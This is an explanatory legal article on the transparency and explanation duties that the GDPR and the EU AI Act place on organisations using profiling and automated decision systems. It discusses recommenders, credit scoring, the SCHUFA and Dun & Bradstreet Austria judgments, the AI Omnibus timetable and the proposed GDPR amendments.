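# Transparency duties for AI systems under the GDPR and the EU AI Act, and the deployments they do not cover

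## What the two laws require and whom they bind

The European Union has two general laws on what organisations must tell people about automated systems. The *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) governs the use of personal data and has applied since May 2018. The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) of 2024 governs the supply and use of AI systems and takes effect in stages that run until 2030. Both laws impose specific duties in specific situations, so an organisation first has to work out which situation it is in. Neither law contains a general duty to explain what a computer has decided or recommended.

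Suppose a woman applies for a mobile phone contract and the operator turns her down because an automated credit check gave her a poor score, without any employee looking at the application. She can demand an explanation of how her data led to that result, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2025 in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She then visits an online shoe shop, where software ranks the shoes by what it has inferred about her taste. The shop has to tell her that it uses her browsing history to personalise the page, but neither the GDPR nor the AI Act obliges it to tell her why a particular pair came first. This is true even though the ranking software may be more complicated than the credit check, because the GDPR's duty to explain depends on how seriously a decision affects the person and on whether a human took part in it.

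### Five things called transparency

Both laws use the word "transparency" loosely, and a company can easily supply one kind of it while owing another.

The most common transparency duty requires an organisation to tell people that it uses their data. Under Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, the organisation must say who it is, why it wants the data, on what legal basis it relies, who will receive the data and how long it will keep them. It must provide this information when it collects the data directly from the person, or within a month at most if it gets them elsewhere. This privacy notice can be complete and accurate without explaining how any software works.

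The same two articles also require information on how a system works, but in a much smaller class of cases. An organisation that takes an *Article 22 decision*, meaning one that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences. It must do this before anyone asks, so the account has to be general enough to serve every applicant.

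An explanation of one result concerns a single applicant and comes after that result. Article 15 of the GDPR, the right of access, repeats the phrase about the logic involved, and the Court applied this article in the Dun & Bradstreet case. The AI Act's counterpart is Article 86. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a republished version of the consolidated law, summarises it as providing that affected persons may obtain explanations of individual decisions based on systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses such as recruitment and education.

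Much of what the AI Act calls transparency is documentation that one company gives another and the public never sees. The main example is the instructions for use, in which the maker of a system tells its business customer what the system is for and how to operate it properly. Makers of general-purpose AI models, the large models on which other companies build their products, must also document those models. That documentation goes mainly to authorities and to the companies that build on the models, and hardly any of it goes to the people affected by the finished products.

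Finally, Article 50 of the AI Act requires labels in certain cases to tell people that they are dealing with a machine or looking at synthetic content. A label on a chatbot does not explain why the chatbot gave a particular answer.

### Controllers, providers and deployers

The GDPR places its main duties on the *controller*, the person or body that decides, alone or with others, why and how to process personal data. The person whom the data concern is the *data subject*. The AI Act instead assigns duties according to a party's role in relation to an AI system. A *provider* develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. A provider may therefore have duties under the Act without ever seeing a record about the people its system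 sorts.

One company can hold all three roles. If the shoe shop's own engineers build the ranking software, the shop is a provider even though it doesn't sell the software, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supply "for own use". The shop is also a deployer because it runs the software on its site, and a controller because it chose to use its customers' clicks to produce a ranking.

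If the shop buys the software instead, the vendor is the provider, and the shop remains deployer and controller. If the vendor also hosts the customer records and works on them only as the shop instructs, the GDPR makes it a *processor*, with lighter duties. The labels in the contract do not settle these roles, so a vendor that starts using those records to improve its product for other clients also becomes a controller for that use, because it is now deciding the purpose itself.

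Both laws can apply to companies outside the EU. The GDPR applies to a foreign controller that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. The AI Act applies to providers anywhere in the world that place systems on the EU market, and to foreign providers and deployers whose systems produce output for use in the EU.

### Personal data, profiling and AI systems

*Personal data* are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living individual. Article 4 of the GDPR lists location data and online identifiers among the things that can identify someone, so a shop that knows a visitor only by a cookie number will usually be handling personal data. The European Commission gives a company registration number, a generic company e-mail address and anonymised data as examples of data that are not personal.

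*Profiling* is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as interests, reliability or behaviour. The shop profiles a visitor when it predicts from last month's clicks that they like boots, but not when it sorts the page by price or shows everyone the same bestsellers.

The first question under the AI Act is whether there is an *AI system*. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the whole Act, gives the definition in force. An AI system is machine-based, operates with some degree of autonomy, and infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". It may adapt after deployment but need not. The decisive requirement is inference, and Recital 12 of the Act excludes software that only executes rules written entirely by people,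 such as a program that rejects every applicant with an unpaid bill.

The two laws overlap, but each covers systems the other does not. The program that rejects debtors is not an AI system, but it can make a decision covered by Article 22 because the GDPR applies to automated processing whether or not it uses AI. A model that predicts when a factory pump will fail is an AI system but may involve no personal data. The shop's ranking model, trained on customers' behaviour, falls under both laws.

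Where both laws apply, complying with one is no defence under the other. Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, subject to two provisions. Article 4a allows organisations, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias, and Article 59 concerns the re-use of personal data in regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test environments. Neither provision affects the duties to inform and explain. A company may therefore have duties under the GDPR even when the AI Act imposes no requirements on its system.

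### What falls outside the AI Act

The AI Act imposes no duties on individuals who deploy AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity, whatever the level of risk. This exclusion applies only to the user, so the company whose chatbot someone consults at home is still a provider under the Act.

The AI Act has two exclusions for research. The first covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The second covers research, testing and development on any system before it reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A shop that tests an unfinished ranking model on live customers therefore cannot rely on the second exclusion.

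The Act exempts most free and open-source AI systems. It still applies if a provider markets such a system, or puts it into service, as a high-risk one, or if Article 5 (the prohibited practices) or Article 50 covers it. The exemption therefore covers an open-source shoe recommender but not an open-source tool for rejecting job applicants. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

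The GDPR also has a household exemption, but it has none for open-source software and only specific derogations for research. A university that runs an experimental recommender on real students' data may have the full set of duties under the GDPR even if it has none under the AI Act.

### When the duties start

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), commonly called the AI Omnibus, changed the AI Act's timetable. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. Its recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and delays in setting up the national authorities that will supervise the rules. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on a later finding that the standards were ready. Parliament and Council both rejected this and chose fixed dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*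 (2026), an account of the negotiations by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Act in general, including Article 50 on AI interaction and AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of synthetic output (Article 50(2)) by systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the stand-alone uses in Annex III |
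| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for use by public authorities |

The first two dates have passed. Providers of older image, audio, video and text generators had four extra months to mark their output, which are now over. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, points out in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that this extension never applied to the rest of Article 50. A company whose chatbot talks to the public has had to disclose that fact since August.

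The August 2030 deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities applies only to systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin. Under Article 111(2) of the AI Act, as published in the Official Journal, systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities lose the exemption in 2030 even if their design has not changed. A ministry that buys a newly launched Annex III system in 2028 therefore gets no grace period. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives the 2030 date without mentioning that it covers only existing systems.

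For private companies, the exemption has no end date. The European Parliament and Council explain in recital 39 that if one unit was lawfully on the market before the deadline, all later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore be sold for years without meeting any of the high-risk duties, provided its maker does not significantly change the design. It is harder to say which changes are significant. Recital 177 of the AI Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines by reference to the system's initial conformity assessment. That definition is hard to apply to a system that never had to undergo one.

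The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act has formally applied since August 2026, because the AI Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and Article 86 lies elsewhere in the Act. But the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in Section 1 and does not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027. The more natural reading is that the right covers no decisions before then.

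The GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed separate amendments to it, known as the GDPR Omnibus proposal. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they want to keep the current definition of personal data and still had to negotiate with Parliament. The existing text remains binding until those talks produce a law.

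### Fines

Breaches of the GDPR's information and access duties fall in its upper tier of fines, which allows up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The lower tier, up to €10 million or 2 per cent, mainly covers organisational duties such as keeping records and securing data.

The AI Act caps fines at €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, €15 million or 3 per cent for breaches of most other duties, including Article 50, and €7.5 million or 1 per cent for giving authorities misleading information. According to Eduverse, providers of general-purpose models face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent. For large companies the higher figure applies, as under the GDPR. For small and medium-sized enterprises the lower one applies, and the AI Omnibus extended this relief to slightly larger firms, known as small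 mid-caps, for the two lower tiers of fines.

The maximum fines under the two laws differ greatly for small companies. A shop with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €300,000 under the AI Act for a missing chatbot label, while the theoretical maximum under the GDPR for a defective privacy notice is €20 million. Both laws require fines to be proportionate, so a small shop should not expect to pay anything near €20 million. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fines for the same two failings are €60 million and €80 million.

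### The order of the tests

An organisation can work out which duties apply to it by asking the following questions in order. A yes to one question does not remove the need to ask the next, because the duties accumulate.

1. Does the system process personal data, and does it profile people? If it processes personal data at all, the controller owes notice, whatever the technology.
2. Does it take Article 22 decisions? If so, the controller must also describe the logic involved and, on request, explain the individual result.
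3. Is it an AI system, and does Article 6 of the AI Act make it high-risk? The answer depends largely on its *intended purpose*, the use for which the provider designs, documents and advertises it. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems have separate disclosure duties, subject to the dates above.
4. Does it interact with people, generate content, or do anything else that Article 50 covers? This question arises for every AI system, high-risk or not.
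5. Do rules for online platforms, consumer sales or a particular sector require something more?
6. If none of these calls for an explanation of the system's results, does the organisation want to give one anyway, and how will it check that the explanation is true?

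## Telling people that their data are used to profile them

The duty to give notice applies even when the processing has little effect on people, so a shoe shop that predicts which boots a visitor will like must give notice, just as a credit agency must.

### Fairness and plain language

Article 5(1)(a) of the GDPR requires controllers to process data "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner". Fairness and transparency are separate requirements. A shop that accurately describes a practice its customers would never expect may be transparent and still treat them unfairly. Article 5(2) requires the controller to be able to demonstrate compliance, so the shop should be able to show a regulator which notice visitors saw and when.

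Article 12 requires information to be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, in clear and plain language. It is hard to be both concise and complete, so the usual solution is a layered notice, with a short statement on the first screen and links to the detail. The Article 29 Working Party, the joint body of national data protection authorities until 2018, recommended layering in its guidelines on transparency and gave examples of good and bad wording. It rejected a statement that a company may use personal data to offer "personalised services", because readers cannot tell what the personalisation involves. It approved a sentence in which a retailer tells customers that it keeps their shopping history and uses past purchases to suggest other products. That sentence identifies the data and their use, but does not explain how the software picks one product over another.

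### What a recommender's notice must contain

The content and timing of the notice depend partly on where the data come from. Article 13 applies to data the controller collects from the person, which in the Working Party's view includes data it gathers by observation, such as clicks. The shop must give this notice when it collects the data. Article 14 applies to data from elsewhere, such as a list bought from a data broker. For such data, the shop must give notice within one month, or by the time it first contacts the person or passes the data on, if that is sooner.

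Inferences fit neither description neatly, since nobody tells the shop that a visitor likes boots. In *Másdi* (2024), a case about Hungarian Covid certificates, the EU's Court of Justice treated data that a controller generates itself as not collected from the person, so Article 14 applies. If the same reasoning holds for a recommender, the shop must list the categories of data it infers, a disclosure that Article 14 requires but Article 13 does not.

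| Item | Provision | What the shoe shop might write |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the controller | 13(1)(a), 14(1)(a) | Its name and contact details |
| Purpose and legal basis | 13(1)(c), 14(1)(c) | "We use the pages you view and the shoes you buy to decide which shoes to show you first. We rely on our legitimate interests." |
| Legitimate interest relied on | 13(1)(d), 14(2)(b) | "We want to sell more shoes by showing you ones you are likely to buy." |
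| Recipients, or categories of them | 13(1)(e), 14(1)(e) | "The company that hosts our website" |
| Retention period, or how the shop sets it | 13(2)(a), 14(2)(a) | "Twelve months after your last visit" |
| Rights, including complaint to a regulator | 13(2)(b) to (d), 14(2)(c) to (e) | How to get a copy, correct or erase data, object, or withdraw consent |
| Categories of data | 14(1)(d) only | "Your estimated shoe size, favourite styles and price range" |
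| Source | 14(2)(f) only | "We worked these out from your visits." |

A controller must also give the contact details of its data protection officer if it has one, and disclose any transfer of the data outside the EU. If the shop later wants to use the same profiles for a new purpose, such as setting individual prices, it has to tell customers before it starts.

Omitting the legitimate interest from a privacy notice can make the processing itself unlawful. In *Mousse* (2025), the Court of Justice considered a French railway ticket seller that required customers to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" so that it could personalise its commercial messages. The Court held that a company cannot rely on a legitimate interest if it did not tell customers of that interest when it collected their data. A shop that does not state its interest in the notice therefore risks losing the legal basis for its recommender.

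If the recommender makes no Article 22 decisions, Articles 13 and 14 do not specifically require the notice to state the type of model, the weight it gives to each signal, how often its predictions are right, or why it ranked a particular product first. The shop can meet the requirement to state a purpose by saying that it ranks shoes by browsing history, even if last week's purchases count for far more than last year's.

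### Drawing attention to the right to object

Under Article 21 of the GDPR, a person can object to profiling that a controller bases on legitimate interests or a public task. The controller must then stop unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override the person's interests. If the profiling is for direct marketing, the right to object is absolute and the person does not have to give a reason.

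The shop must bring this right explicitly to the visitor's attention, separately from other information, no later than its first communication with them. A line deep in a privacy policy is not enough. Separate presentation matters because people otherwise have little reason to know they can switch the profiling off.

It is not always clear which version of the right to object applies to a recommender. Personalised advertising is direct marketing. A shop that only changes the order in which it displays its own products could argue that this is part of running a shop, not direct marketing, even though it does so to sell. Letting everyone opt out is a small burden, so a cautious shop would treat every objection as absolute.

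The right to object does not cover profiling based on consent, which a person can withdraw instead, or on a contract. The legal basis a controller chooses therefore determines which way of stopping the profiling its notice has to offer.

### Whether the law requires an explanation of ordinary profiling

The notice described so far tells people that profiling takes place, but controllers may also have to explain how it works. Article 13(2)(f) of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) requires controllers to disclose the existence of Article 22 decisions "and, at least in those cases, meaningful information about the logic involved". Articles 14(2)(g) and 15(1)(h) repeat the phrase. Because of the words "at least", the duty to explain the logic may extend to other cases, most obviously ordinary profiling.

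On the broad reading, the duty to explain the logic involved extends beyond Article 22 decisions, because legislators who wanted to confine it to those decisions could have left out the words "at least in those cases". Recital 63, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, supports this reading by saying that people should learn "the logic involved in any automatic personal data processing". Recital 60 adds that controllers should tell people that profiling exists and what its consequences are, and provide any further information that fairness requires in the circumstances. The Working Party relied on recital 60 in its separate guidelines on automated decisions and profiling, which say that controllers must explain clearly and simply how the profiling works.

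The narrow reading treats the words "at least" as an invitation to disclose more, not a duty. They set a minimum without identifying any further cases, so a controller could not tell from the text when it had to do more, although it would face the GDPR's upper tier of fines for guessing wrong. The words may simply be a leftover from the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive that gave people access to the logic of automatic processing "at least" for automated decisions. A directive instructs national parliaments, and there the phrase set the minimum that national law had to provide, whereas the GDPR applies directly, without national legislation. Recitals cannot fill the gap, because under the Court's settled case law they help to interpret an article but cannot add a duty to it.

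The Working Party's guidelines also contain the strongest support for the narrow reading. They describe giving information about the logic as "good practice" for profiling that falls outside Article 22. The same passage says that controllers must in any case tell people enough to make the processing fair. The two statements are compatible if controllers must give the general explanation in the approved retail example (which data are used, and for what result) but may choose whether to explain the criteria.

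*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) does not settle the dispute, because the Court of Justice treated the question as one about Article 22 decisions and answered only that. Its reasoning nonetheless leans towards the narrow reading. The Court says the main purpose of the information about logic is to let people contest an automated decision, and they have no such right for a ranking of shoes. Supporters of the broad reading can point to another passage, where the Court recalls that access in general serves to help people correct their data or object to processing. Knowing how a profile works would help someone object to it. But people can object to marketing without giving a reason, so this argument is weakest for the tools that most people encounter.

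The narrow reading is more likely to prevail as a general rule, but even under it, controllers need to do more than provide the information listed in Article 13. They should tell people that they are being profiled and what the consequences are, since recital 60 treats both disclosures as part of fairness. In unusual cases, fairness may also require some explanation of the criteria. For example, a shop that infers pregnancy from purchases and changes its offers accordingly would find it hard to argue that "we personalise your experience" told customers enough.

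### Getting a copy of inferred interests and scores

A person who wants more than the notice can ask for it under Article 15. The controller must confirm whether it holds data about them, provide a copy free of charge and supply much of the information in the notice. It has one month to respond, which it can extend by two months for complex or numerous requests. The person does not have to say why they want the data. In *FT* (2023), the Court of Justice upheld a patient's right to a free copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a possible malpractice claim.

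People can get more specific information by making an access request than they got from the notice. The notice may refer to "advertising partners", for example, but in a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service the Court held that a person who asks is entitled to know who the recipients are. The controller may give categories of recipients instead only if it cannot identify the recipients or if the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

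The right also covers information that the controller has worked out about a person. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an accountancy examination, the Court held that personal data include opinions and assessments as long as they relate to the person, so an examiner's comments on a script counted as the candidate's data. In *CRIF* (2023), a case about another Austrian credit agency, it held that personal data also include information that results from processing, such as an assessment of someone's creditworthiness. A stored statement that a visitor likes boots, or a score of 0.8 for interest in hiking, is the same kind of information.

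The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which succeeded the Working Party, expressly lists the results of a "personalization or recommendation process" among the inferred data covered by the right of access. The Working Party had already advised controllers to disclose the data they feed into a profile and the segments they place a person in. By contrast, the Article 20 right to move data to another service covers only data that the person provided, so a customer can see a shop's inferences about them but cannot demand them in portable form.

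In an older case, *YS* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits asked for the internal memorandum in which an official had analysed their cases. The Court decided that the facts about them were personal data but the legal analysis was not. By analogy, a controller can argue that a recommender's ranking rules are analysis and not personal data, because they are the same for everyone. Given the Court's later decision in *CRIF*, that argument does not extend to the score that the rules assign to one customer.

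Many recommenders do not store readable labels but represent each customer as a list of several hundred numbers learned from behaviour, none of which stands for boots or anything else on its own. These numbers relate to the customer and so fall under the right of access, but the customer would learn nothing from a printout of them. In *CRIF* the Court of Justice required a copy that is faithful and intelligible, and it accepted that a person may need context to understand data that a controller generated from other data. A shop could meet that standard by adding the product categories closest to the customer's numbers, although the Court has not ruled on how much context a shop must add.

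A system may also calculate a score while building a page and then discard it. The right of access covers the data a controller holds when it handles the request, and the GDPR does not require a controller to keep data just to answer future requests. An online shop that discards its scores may therefore be able to hand over a complete record of a person's clicks without any of the scores it calculated from them.

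Controllers often invoke trade secrets to withhold information. Article 15(4) protects the rights of others. Under recital 63, these include trade secrets and software copyright, but protecting them must not lead to a refusal of all information. A list of a customer's inferred interests reveals little about the code that produced it, so secrecy is a poor reason to withhold the list.

### What regulators have penalised

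The French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google €50 million in January 2019 over personalised advertising. Google had scattered information about its purposes, retention periods and categories of data across several documents, and users sometimes needed five or six clicks to reach the relevant part. For some data it gave no retention period. The CNIL also found that Google had explained the purposes too vaguely and the legal basis unclearly, and that users had not validly consented. France's highest administrative court upheld the fine in 2020. The decision shows that a company can breach Article 12 even when it has published the information, if that information is hard to reach.

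In June 2023, the CNIL fined Criteo €40 million. Criteo tracks people's browsing to show them advertisements for products they have looked at. Its privacy policy omitted some purposes and described others in broad terms. When people requested access to their data, Criteo sent extracts from three of the six tables in its database, although others also held personal data, and did not explain the extracts well enough for recipients to understand them. The fine also covered other breaches, including a failure to prove that people had consented to the tracking.

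In October 2024, the Irish Data Protection Commission fined LinkedIn a much larger sum, €310 million, for analysing members' behaviour and targeting advertisements at them. It found that LinkedIn had no valid legal basis, had treated members unfairly and had not properly informed them of the legal bases it claimed. Most large cases combine such findings, so it is hard to tell how large a fine a poor notice would bring by itself.

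Aggregate figures have the same problem. Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB to probe into GDPR transparency and information obligations* cites a tally by the data company Statista of €252 million in fines for insufficient information up to February 2025, which made this the fifth most common type of violation. The LinkedIn fine alone exceeds that total, so the tally must count that case under another heading. The total fines from all decisions that criticised a notice would be far higher.

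In these three decisions, the regulators objected to missing purposes, unclear legal bases, incomplete copies and information that people could not find. None of the decisions depended on a failure to explain why a particular person saw a particular advertisement.

More evidence on ordinary notices is coming. The EDPB's *CEF 2026* (2026) announced that 25 national authorities had agreed to spend the year checking how controllers in different sectors comply with Articles 12 to 14. Some opened enforcement proceedings, while others only gathered facts and could follow up later. The Brandenburg authority chose to focus on recruitment agencies. The authorities planned to compare their findings in the second half of 2026 and then draft a joint report, which the EDPB has yet to publish. Its report on the 2025 action, about the right to erasure, came out in 2026, so results on notices may not appear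 until 2027.

### What the GDPR Omnibus proposal would change

The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would relax both notice and access, but it would not touch the words "at least in those cases".

The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, would widen an existing exemption from the duty to notify people who already have the information. The wider exemption is meant for controllers with a direct and clearly limited relationship to the person, such as a craftsman and his clients or a sports club and its members. They would have to handle little personal data, in ways unlikely to create a high risk, and have reasonable grounds to think that the person already knows who they are and why they want the data. A shop that logs every click to train a ranking model would not qualify. People would keep their right of access even where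 the exemption applied. A separate exemption would let researchers publish a general notice if contacting people individually would take disproportionate effort.

The proposed changes to the right of access matter more for personalisation. Controllers can already refuse a "manifestly unfounded or excessive" request or charge for it. The Commission wanted to extend this to requests from people who abuse the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". That wording fits poorly with *FT*, in which the patient wanted his records for a lawsuit. According to an analysis on Mondaq, which republishes lawyers' commentary, a proposed recital would also let controllers prove only to a "reasonable level" that a request is excessive, but the practical effect is speculative because the exemption would still require an abuse.

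The Council of the EU's June draft shifted the emphasis to whether the controller can demonstrate an abusive intention. Its examples include people who offer to withdraw a request in return for a benefit, or who make one solely to obtain compensation for an alleged infringement. Repeated requests would not automatically be excessive. A customer who wants to see what a shop has inferred about them fits none of these examples. Journalists and campaigners who file many similar requests to study a recommender would have more reason to worry if a controller could portray their purpose as harassment.

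Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that the position the member states agreed in October would still make it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive requests, though the Council's press release does not specify how much easier. But the position would also extend the right to object under Article 21 to all processing of personal data by AI, whatever its legal basis. A shop that now relies on a contract or on consent for an AI recommender would then have to revise its notice and let customers object.

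None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and that negotiations cannot begin until Parliament adopts its own, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Parliament has many amendments to consider before then. *Ranking*, by the privacy organisation noyb, analyses more than 1,000 amendments to the parts on the GDPR and electronic privacy.

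## Explaining a decision made by automated means

When an organisation makes a GDPR Article 22 decision about someone, that person can use Article 15(1)(h) to ask about the logic as well as the data. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice identified three conditions for such a decision: a decision, solely automated processing, and a legal or similarly significant effect. Article 22 does not cover a system that fails any of them.

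### What counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the Court calls OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose her data and erase some entries. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts.

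If the Court had accepted that argument, OQ could not have obtained an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA, which knew how it had calculated the score, said it had made no decision, and the lender that did make one would not normally know how the score was calculated. The Court therefore held that an agency makes an Article 22 decision when it calculates a score if a third party "draws strongly" on that score to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

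Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this result depends on a finding of fact about how lenders behave. The same score may be an Article 22 decision for one bank but not for another that gives it little weight. An agency cannot tell which is the case from its own files, so it has to find out how its customers use its scores. The ruling concerns credit agencies, but the reasoning would also fit a company that scores job applicants for employers who nearly always follow its ranking.

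### Whether a person took part

An organisation can take a decision out of the scope of Article 22 by having a person actually make it. According to the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), that person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the system's output without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

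The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this condition to platform work in April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber argued that the decisions were not solely automated because its employees had reviewed the cases. The court was not persuaded that this review was much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not explained the reviewers' qualifications and knowledge. Deactivation also affected the drivers significantly, since it cut them off from their work on the platform, so Uber had to explain the decisions.

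An employer or lender that relies on human review therefore needs evidence of what the reviewers do. Useful records cover what information they see, how long they spend on each case and how often they disagree with the system. An accurate system seldom needs correcting, so a low rate of disagreement does not prove that the review is a formality. But a reviewer who sees only a score and a recommendation has no basis for disagreeing.

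The SCHUFA judgment makes it harder for a lender to rely on human review to avoid Article 22 when another company produces the score. The Court held that the decision was based solely on automated processing because SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, and it did not ask whether a bank employee had looked at OQ's application. Review by a bank employee can still affect whether Article 22 applies, but only if it makes the bank depend less on the score.

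### Whether the effect is serious enough

A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's legal rights or status. The Working Party's examples are cancelling a contract, denying child benefit and refusing entry to a country. A "similarly significant" effect must be comparable in weight but need not change any right. Examples in the guidelines include decisions about credit, access to health services, jobs and university admission. The guidelines also list signs of significance, such as a lasting impact on the person or a considerable influence on their circumstances, behaviour or choices.

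Most targeted advertising does not reach this threshold. The Working Party's example is an advertisement for a mainstream online fashion shop, aimed at women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels region who are likely to be interested in clothes. But the Working Party says other advertising might qualify, depending on how intrusively the company tracks people across websites and devices, what those people expect, how the company delivers the advertisement and whether it exploits a known vulnerability. For instance, if a company repeatedly shows someone in financial difficulty advertisements for high-interest loans, that person may take one out and fall further into debt.

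Individual pricing can also qualify if the price is so high that it effectively bars someone from a product. Charging one customer €2 more for boots falls far short of that. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Court of Justice has cited them with approval. The Court has not yet ruled on when advertising or pricing qualifies.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is weak authority for the view that the threshold for a significant effect is low, even though the phone contract at stake cost only €10 a month. The Court of Justice did not examine whether losing such a contract met the threshold. An Austrian court had already ordered the credit agency to provide information under Article 15(1)(h), that order was final, and the questions referred to the Court of Justice concerned only what the information had to contain.

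### When the law allows the decision at all

An organisation that meets all three conditions has to check whether it is allowed to make the decision before working out how to explain it. Lawyers long disagreed over whether Article 22 forbids these decisions or merely lets people object to them. In SCHUFA the Court called the article "a prohibition in principle", which applies even if nobody invokes it.

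The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The Working Party reads "necessary" strictly, so an organisation cannot rely on a contract if an effective and less intrusive method exists. It accepts that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to draw up a shortlist. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, the organisation needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

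When an automated decision relies on the contract or consent exception, Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to have a human intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. The reviewer must be able to reverse the result and should take account of anything new that the person submits. When a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards, and in the Court's view these must include the same three rights.

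The organisation's privacy notice must already have described the logic in general terms. The Working Party suggests that a lender list the main characteristics it considers, where it gets them and why they matter, and give contact details for anyone who wants a refusal reconsidered. For an insurer that bases premiums on driving behaviour, it suggests an app that compares fictional drivers, so customers can see how much more they would pay for hard braking. Scholars argued for years over whether people could demand more than this general description.

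### The dispute over a right to explanation

The words "right to explanation" do not appear in the GDPR. Recital 71 says people should be able "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but Article 22(3), which lists the binding safeguards, does not include this.

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi concluded from the omission that no such right existed. They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining a particular decision. A privacy notice comes before any decision, so "logic involved" in Articles 13 and 14 can only refer to the system in general. They argued that the phrase should have the same meaning in Article 15, which also speaks of "envisaged" consequences, a word that suggests the future. They also relied on the drafting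 history. The European Parliament had wanted the article itself to provide for an explanation of the decision, but the final text mentions one only in the recital.

Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it and must at least enable that person to use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation could be separated. If a system always gives the same output for the same input, someone who fully understands the system and knows their own data can work out why they got their result.

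The regulators' guidelines were closer to the sceptics' view. Under them, Article 15(1)(h) requires general information, such as the factors and their overall weight, "rather than an explanation of a particular decision". Veale and Edwards (2017), in *Clarity, Surprises, and Further Questions*, found that the draft guidelines only partly clarified the matter and perhaps added to the confusion. The question stayed open until the Court of Justice answered it in 2025.

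### A refusal over €10 a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a phone operator turned down an applicant, CK, because an assessment by Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) showed that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, and D&B challenged the order, citing a trade secret.

In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that D&B had broken Article 15(1)(h). D&B had sent CK a score and said that D&B gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". This did not enable her to understand how the score was produced. The court's decision became final, but D&B provided nothing more. Vienna's city council, responsible for enforcing the decision, declined to act because it thought D&B had already said enough. CK then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna.

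That court noticed that the information D&B had given CK, including the score, showed that her credit standing was very good, although the profile that led to the refusal must have shown the opposite. Either D&B had explained a different calculation from the one the operator used, or its explanation was wrong, and CK could not find out which.

The court appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list of what D&B should disclose:

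- the personal data it had used to form each factor, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had assigned to CK for each factor
- the intervals within which it gave different data the same value

The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's assessment. CK could then have checked the explanation against other people's results. The Vienna court thought that no one could verify what D&B had told CK without this much information, and asked the Court of Justice whether Article 15(1)(h) required D&B to provide it.

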